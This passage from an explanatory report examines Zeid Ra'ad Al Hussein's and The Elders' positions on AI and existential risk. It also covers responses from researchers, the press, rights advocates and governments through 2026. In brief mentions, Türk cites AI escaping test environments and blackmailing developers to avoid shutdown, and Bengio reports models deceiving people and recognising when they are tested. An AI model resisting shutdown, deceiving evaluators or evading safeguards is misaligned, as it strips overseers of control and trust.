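He was gloomier at a colloquium at the University of Pennsylvania, where he taught after leaving the UN. The Pennsylvania Gazette printed his remarks. He imagined a society in which people prove who they are and pay for food with a retina scan, and asked what would happen if a government deleted someone's file. "It effectively renders you dead," he said. He feared that a cyberattack could take away the systems everyone now depends on and send civilisation "back to square one". He also described a hypothetical war between the United States and China in which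 Congress forces technology platforms to help the war effort and the authorities demand the digital records of Chinese Americans who have travelled to China. He cited the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War as a precedent.

Here Zeid did describe a danger to civilisation from technology, but he did not name AI. He attributed the danger to dependence on digital systems combined with a government that nobody can restrain in a crisis. He said engineers should work with ethicists, historians, social scientists and human rights groups. He also thought people should give up less of their data where they have little reason to trust the courts.

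### The podcast episode on sharing AI's benefits

Zeid's longest public discussion of AI came much later, in "AI for ALL", his 34-minute episode of The Elders' *ProHuman* podcast, released on 5 August 2026. Yolanda Lannquist of the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on spreading the gains from AI, first explains why developing countries in Africa may miss out on those gains. Zeid then talks to Eugênio Garcia, Brazil's tech ambassador, about how to share them fairly across the world.

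According to the producers' notes, the AI boom has created a new generation of billionaires, but there is no mechanism for sharing the profits with everyone else, even though the technology depends on other people's data and labour. The notes do not quote Zeid, so they establish his topic but not his opinions. They don't indicate whether he favours a tax, a shared fund or cheaper access to computing power, or how he would persuade the countries that lead in AI to agree.

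The Elders summarise the six episodes on their website, and the division of subjects is clear:

| Episode | Host | Main guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No Borders | Mary Robinson | Yoshua Bengio | Why countries cannot handle AI's risks alone |
| 2. Red Lines | Mary Robinson | Stuart Russell | Which uses and behaviours to ban, and how to enforce the bans |
| 3. Safety First | Juan Manuel Santos | David Song | International safety standards |
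| 4. A Better Path | Helen Clark | Sam Ramadori | How governments can cooperate on trustworthy AI |
| 5. AI for ALL | Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein | Eugênio Garcia | How to spread AI's benefits fairly |
| 6. ProHuman Institutions | Mary Robinson | Julia Morse | Whether AI needs new international institutions |

Robinson covered the two subjects closest to the argument that AI is an existential threat. In the notes to her episode with Russell, the producers call for enforceable red lines to prevent "catastrophic and existential outcomes", and they introduce her last episode by asking how to govern a technology that could threaten civilisation. Santos and Clark dealt with standards and with rivalry between the United States and China. Zeid's is the only episode mainly about who gains from AI, and a listener could accept its whole premise without believing that AI endangers humanity.

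His topic still matters to the group's wider case, because countries that expect nothing from AI have less reason to accept international rules on it. The Elders had insisted since 2023 that poorer countries share in the benefits. But the assignment doesn't show what his own priorities are. When *Foreign Policy* released a trailer for The Elders' series on 28 May, the description already included the question of how the benefits could be "spread equitably across the globe", so he may simply have been the host who took a question already planned for the series.

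### The causes he chooses

When Zeid can choose his subject, he usually talks about war, international law and the UN. *'The Elders' Highlight Global Leadership Vacuum Amid Climate and Pandemic Threats* (Cullinan, 2025), published on 23 September 2025, covers an event the group held in New York during the UN General Assembly. Zeid said it was amazing "how bereft we are of profound ideas", and gave the starvation of children in Gaza as his example. The Elders' board made AI a programme the following month.

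In March 2026 he discussed the war with Iran in an NPR interview, *War with Iran could spark new age of nuclear proliferation*, but did not mention AI. He was concerned about Iran's highly enriched uranium. About half of it was believed to be deep underground, and the location of the rest was unknown. He said an American force sent to secure it would have to find all of it, because "not one cylinder can go missing". Terrorists could do extensive damage with a small amount of the material, he said, even without a working bomb. Asked for a remedy, he said governments should return to the basics of non-proliferation and that all of them must be bound by nuclear safeguards. The Elders had proposed much the same system as a model for AI three years earlier.

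Two months later he wrote the group's newsletter, *The choice of the next Secretary-General could decide the UN's fate*. He wanted a Secretary-General with the courage to take unpopular positions and independence from the governments that the UN must hold to account. He urged the General Assembly to use its power to reject the candidate the Security Council recommends. He used the word "existential" twice, first about the appointment, because the UN's future may depend on it, and then at the end, where he promised that The Elders would keep calling for courageous leadership on "shared existential threats", which he did not list.

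He has done more practical work on pandemics. During the Pandemic Agreement negotiations, officials at home could follow the sessions online, which made some delegates more rigid. Global Observatory's *A New Pandemic Agreement* (2025) describes how the International Peace Institute, under Zeid's leadership, held regular retreats at Mont-Pèlerin in Switzerland where delegates from different regions could talk off the record. The institute publishes the *Global Observatory*, so this is a friendly account, but it shows him committing his organisation's time to one of the four threats.

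He was due to draw on that experience in a ten-minute keynote in Athens on 23 June 2026. According to the organisers' advance summary, SNF Nostos' *From impasse to impact*, the theme was that persistence and principled compromise can produce lasting institutions. The summary's examples, which do not include AI, are the revised International Health Regulations, the Pandemic Agreement and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court.

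### Statements he did and did not sign

The last collective text devoted to AI governance that Zeid signed was The Elders' statement of October 2024. He did not sign The Elders' call to action in April 2026, which five members signed: Santos, Robinson, Clark, Elbegdorj and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway. There is no evidence that he objected to it. Ban Ki-moon, Graça Machel and Jilani, who had signed The Elders' first AI statement with him in 2023, did not sign the call either, and he hosted his podcast episode less than four months after the call.

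The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI organised in 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. This goes well beyond anything The Elders have collectively asked for. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Robinson and Richard Branson among the initial signatories. The announcement's headline list does not name Zeid, but it ends with "hundreds of others", so he may still have signed.

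## How did AI-risk researchers, human-rights advocates and governments respond?

Few people responded directly to The Elders, and most of the researchers who did were already working with the group as co-authors, signatories or guests. Human-rights organisations and governments discussed the same dangers in the same years, usually without mentioning The Elders, so their agreement with the group is weak evidence that it persuaded anyone.

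### AI-risk researchers

FLI co-wrote the 2024 open letter, promoted it and still collects signatures for it, so its support is not independent. Hinton and Bengio signed the letter. Russell, whom The Elders billed as "the AI expert" in their film series, later recorded a podcast episode with Robinson. These three are among the best-known people in AI, and their direct responses were all favourable, as one would expect from people who agreed to take part. Independent assessments by AI-safety writers are much harder to find.

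Signature counts give a rough idea of wider enthusiasm. In early September 2026 the website of the Future of Life Institute showed these totals for three of its campaigns:

| Text | Year | Main request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 2023 | Stop training AI more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| Letter with The Elders | 2024 | Long-view leadership on four threats | 2,672 |
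| Statement on Superintelligence | 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 |

The letter with The Elders drew about a twelfth as many signatures as the pause letter. It drew about a fiftieth as many as the superintelligence statement, even though it came out more than a year earlier. A likely reason is that the other two texts each make one demand about AI, which is easier to campaign for than five principles of leadership.

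The signature counts are weak evidence of what AI-risk researchers think, because FLI invites the general public to sign. A person who cares only about the climate could have signed the 2024 letter. Nobody counted the people who read it and declined to sign. The counts also don't measure the letter's influence on the world leaders it addressed.

FLI's own demands have since moved well beyond The Elders'. After a week of speeches on AI at the UN, FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), wrote in *Statement* that the calls for coordination were welcome but not enough. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI systems before companies build or release them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. The statement was not a reply to The Elders, but three days earlier they had written in their principles for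 leaders that the goal of international cooperation on AI "is not to slow progress".

That sentence is also hard to square with another in the same text, in which The Elders observed that some AI companies were "crying out for stronger governance" and told leaders to listen to them. Nine days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), Amodei argued that companies should keep making progress but take the time that safeguards require, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. By then, The Elders were more wary of restraining the speed of AI development than some of the companies they wanted governments to regulate.

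### The press

Journalists responded directly to the 2024 letter, and several presented it as a letter about AI. Nunwick's *AI could pose 'grave danger' to the world, warns open letter* (2024), published on the business site Verdict, applied the words "grave danger" to AI in both the headline and the first sentence. The letter opens with "Our world is in grave danger", but it is referring to the combined danger from all the threats. Business Insider's *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer's grandson among those warning about future AI risks* (2024) also named only AI in its headline.

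The least accurate version appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Oppenheimer's Grandson Signs Letter Saying AI Threatens "Life on Earth"*, a repost of a news story. The signatories wrote that "some of these threats" jeopardise life on earth, and then that they did not yet know how significant the risks of AI would be. The headline omits this uncertainty and attributes the worst outcome to AI, the one threat they were unsure about.

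Outlets emphasized different threats when they covered the letter. edie, a news site on sustainable business, listed the climate and nature crises first, followed by pandemics, conflict and disinformation, and left out AI. Earth4All, a sustainability network, republished the Future of Life Institute letter in full and noted that members of its own economics commission had signed it. Duncan's report for The National, *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*, named all four threats without singling one out. TechSpot also named all four but started with AI.

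The letter listed four threats, so each outlet could choose the one its readers cared about. This probably got the letter more coverage, but people who saw only a headline about AI would have missed both the appeal for better leadership and the signatories' uncertainty about AI.

### Human-rights advocates

Some scholars object that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does through discrimination, surveillance and the power of large companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in March 2023 in reply to FLI's pause letter, before The Elders had issued a statement on AI. They said FLI had focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power.

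The objection has some force. Legislators have limited time, and a company loses little by agreeing that a future system might be dangerous, whereas a ban on a discriminatory hiring tool would reduce its sales now. The objection applies more strongly to The Elders' 2024 letter, which mentions no present harm from AI, than to their 2023 Seoul statement, which named threats to democracy, human rights and equal treatment.

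Other rights advocates treated the two concerns as compatible. Two months after the Seoul statement, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, raised both in an article that did not mention The Elders. *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023) notes that some scientists consider uncontrolled AI at least as urgent an existential risk as climate change, nuclear war or a pandemic. It then turns to disinformation, lost privacy, biased and discriminatory decisions, and job losses. The article neither dismisses nor examines the existential risk.

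IHRB complained that governments and companies talked about "ethics" and "values" but gave little attention to human rights law. It pointed to guidance they could already use, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendations and the UN's principles on business and human rights. The Elders shared that concern for existing law but put most of the responsibility for governing AI on political leaders. IHRB thought it risky to rely only on elected officials "who barely understand the technology", and wanted companies, investors, unions and civil society to share the work.

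Volker Türk, who now holds Zeid's former post as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, changed his emphasis during 2026. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, UN News asked him for the biggest risks to human rights, and he named inequity first, then bias and discrimination (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). He wanted companies to assess AI's effect on human rights when they design, launch and market it, and compared this to the long testing of new medicines.

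He was already speaking of losing control when he compared AI to Frankenstein's monster, "something that you don't control anymore". But he was describing developers with a superficial grasp of ethical principles, and his example was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar, which is a different danger from a system that resists its makers.

Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk". He said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is too powerful. He asked the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines, and he called for independent verification. He also repeated his earlier concerns about AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment.

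Volker Turk's office used "existential" broadly, much as The Elders do. Its examples of the risks were disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Farge's Reuters report, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*. Those would be serious, but they fall far short of extinction.

In the speech, Türk credited industry insiders and did not mention The Elders. His examples suggest that incidents at AI companies also influenced him. His office worked with The Elders that month on a campaign about autonomous weapons, but that is not evidence that the group changed his mind about existential risk.

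A week after the speech, Türk published an open letter with a good reply to the objection about distraction. He wrote that companies' self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" to deal with existing harms or to stop advanced models from getting around human safeguards, Global Issues reports. On this view, both kinds of harm come from the same missing rules. If companies had to report serious incidents, for example, regulators would learn about a tool that wrongly denies people benefits as well as a model that breaks out of a test. Türk also asked governments to verify what AI systems can do and to require companies to check for harm to human rights.

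The reply works for general duties such as reporting and outside testing, but not for every rule. Limiting police use of face recognition does not help control an advanced system, and testing for self-replication does not reveal bias in a hiring tool. Governments still have to decide which rules to write first, and the critics' worry about attention applies to that choice.

### The 2026 call to action

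The Elders brought the two camps together in a joint text, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, dated 27 March 2026. Five Elders and eleven others signed it. Bengio and Russell represent the concern about extreme risks, while Kate Crawford and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman are known for work on AI's current social harms. The other signatories include Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

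The signatories asked governments to manage AI with an urgency that matches the scientific evidence and public concern. They rejected three excuses for inaction: that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. The Elders and their co-signatories then named three areas for urgent action:

- **Peace and security.** Armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons too early, and such systems already help them break international law. The signatories also feared a biological, chemical or nuclear catastrophe.
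- **Rule of law and human rights.** AI makes it easier to watch whole populations, to discriminate and to wear away people's freedoms, and it spreads political falsehoods.
- **Environmental sustainability.** Data centres use more electricity than entire countries and drain water reserves in regions with drought, often at the expense of the most vulnerable people.

They called for a more inclusive global dialogue, with an essential role for the UN, and wrote that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact".

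Crawford and Suchman gained the most from the wording. Two of the three areas and most of the third are about present harm. According to the sentence on AI safety, that field, which grew up around extreme risks, should also take on Crawford and Suchman's subjects. Bengio and Russell gained a warning about catastrophic weapons, a firm rejection of self-regulation, and the support of scholars who often distrust talk of catastrophe. The word "broadened" suits both sides because it adds social effects to AI safety without removing anything.

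To reach agreement, the signatories left out loss of control and the words "existential" and "extinction". They also did not ask for a treaty, an agency, inspections or a ban on any particular use of AI, and they set no deadline. A government could therefore welcome the call and cite its existing plans in response.

A broad coalition can include human control among its demands. In the same month, US conservatives including Steve Bannon joined progressives, trade unions and faith groups in a separate declaration on AI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration's 34 principles include keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. The declaration was not a response to The Elders, and its length left more room for everyone's concerns than a one-page call.

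The Elders restored the missing subject six months later in the first of their September principles, which mentions human rights and human existence in the same sentence. They issued the principles in their own name, so they no longer needed wording that every scientist would accept. That summer's incidents may also have made them bolder.

Direct reactions to the March call were few. Austin (2026), in *Mandela's Legacy in Action* for *Africa Science News*, quoted Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, who said that today's choices would determine "who benefits from AI and who bears its risks". This was one of the few direct responses from a serving government official, but Thigo had also signed the call, so like FLI he was endorsing his own text.

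### Governments

No government appears to have taken up The Elders' 2023 proposal for a treaty and an AI safety agency, and the agency does not exist. UN members instead set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, a smaller step that The Elders had endorsed in October 2024, after the Global Digital Compact proposed it.

*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI. South Korea's president, who chaired the debate, and Britain's deputy prime minister called for formal limits on military AI. The next day, the General Assembly held a meeting to launch its dialogue on AI governance. Delegates discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military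 uses, so they left out the danger of an accidental nuclear launch, which The Elders had stressed in Seoul.

The first full Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and was due to last two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The scientific panel, with 40 experts, presented its first report there. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, summed up its warnings as the speed of AI development, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the damage to truth. He set four priorities:

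1. Common safety standards for the most advanced systems, and common methods for checking their risks.
2. Red lines that protect human rights, with people making the important decisions in justice, health care and policing.
3. Money, skills and computing power for developing countries.
4. Public reporting of AI's use of energy, water and land.

In his second priority, Guterres used "red lines" for discrimination and for decisions that machines should not make about people, whereas The Elders' film used the phrase for systems that copy themselves or help terrorists build weapons. His first priority is closer to what AI-risk researchers want, but he did not propose an agency to enforce the standards.

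Bengio, who signed both the 2024 letter and the 2026 call, now co-chairs the panel, which advises every UN member. He told the Geneva meeting that tests had shown advanced models deceiving people and recognising when they were being tested, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. He had briefed the Security Council himself the year before, so the UN did not need The Elders to bring it that warning.

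The debate intensified at the General Assembly in September 2026, and Aguirre lists the main events. On 21 September, the date on The Elders' principles, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, points out the clash between the American president and the heads of leading American AI companies.

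Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, so he was rejecting international control but not all oversight. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and dismissed them. The Elders group the two dangers so that concern about one supports action on the other. Trump's comparison shows that the grouping can have the opposite effect, because a listener who doubts the climate crisis may come to doubt the danger from AI too.

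China, the other country The Elders want in negotiations, is less hostile. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That position falls short of agreeing to inspections, and without the United States a safety agreement would leave out many of the leading developers. Five days before Trump's speech, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI.

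Governments have worked most directly with The Elders on autonomous weapons. Aguirre's organisation reported on 28 September that six governments had co-sponsored a forum in New York with The Elders, FLI, Türk's office and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement in November, at a review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons. The coalition is broad partly because people can join it without believing in an existential threat. Machines that choose whom to kill raise concerns about human rights and the laws of war regardless of what happens to advanced AI.

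The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, after Guterres has left office. Zeid argued in May 2026 that the choice of the next Secretary-General could decide the UN's fate. In November, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice is also critical for AI governance.
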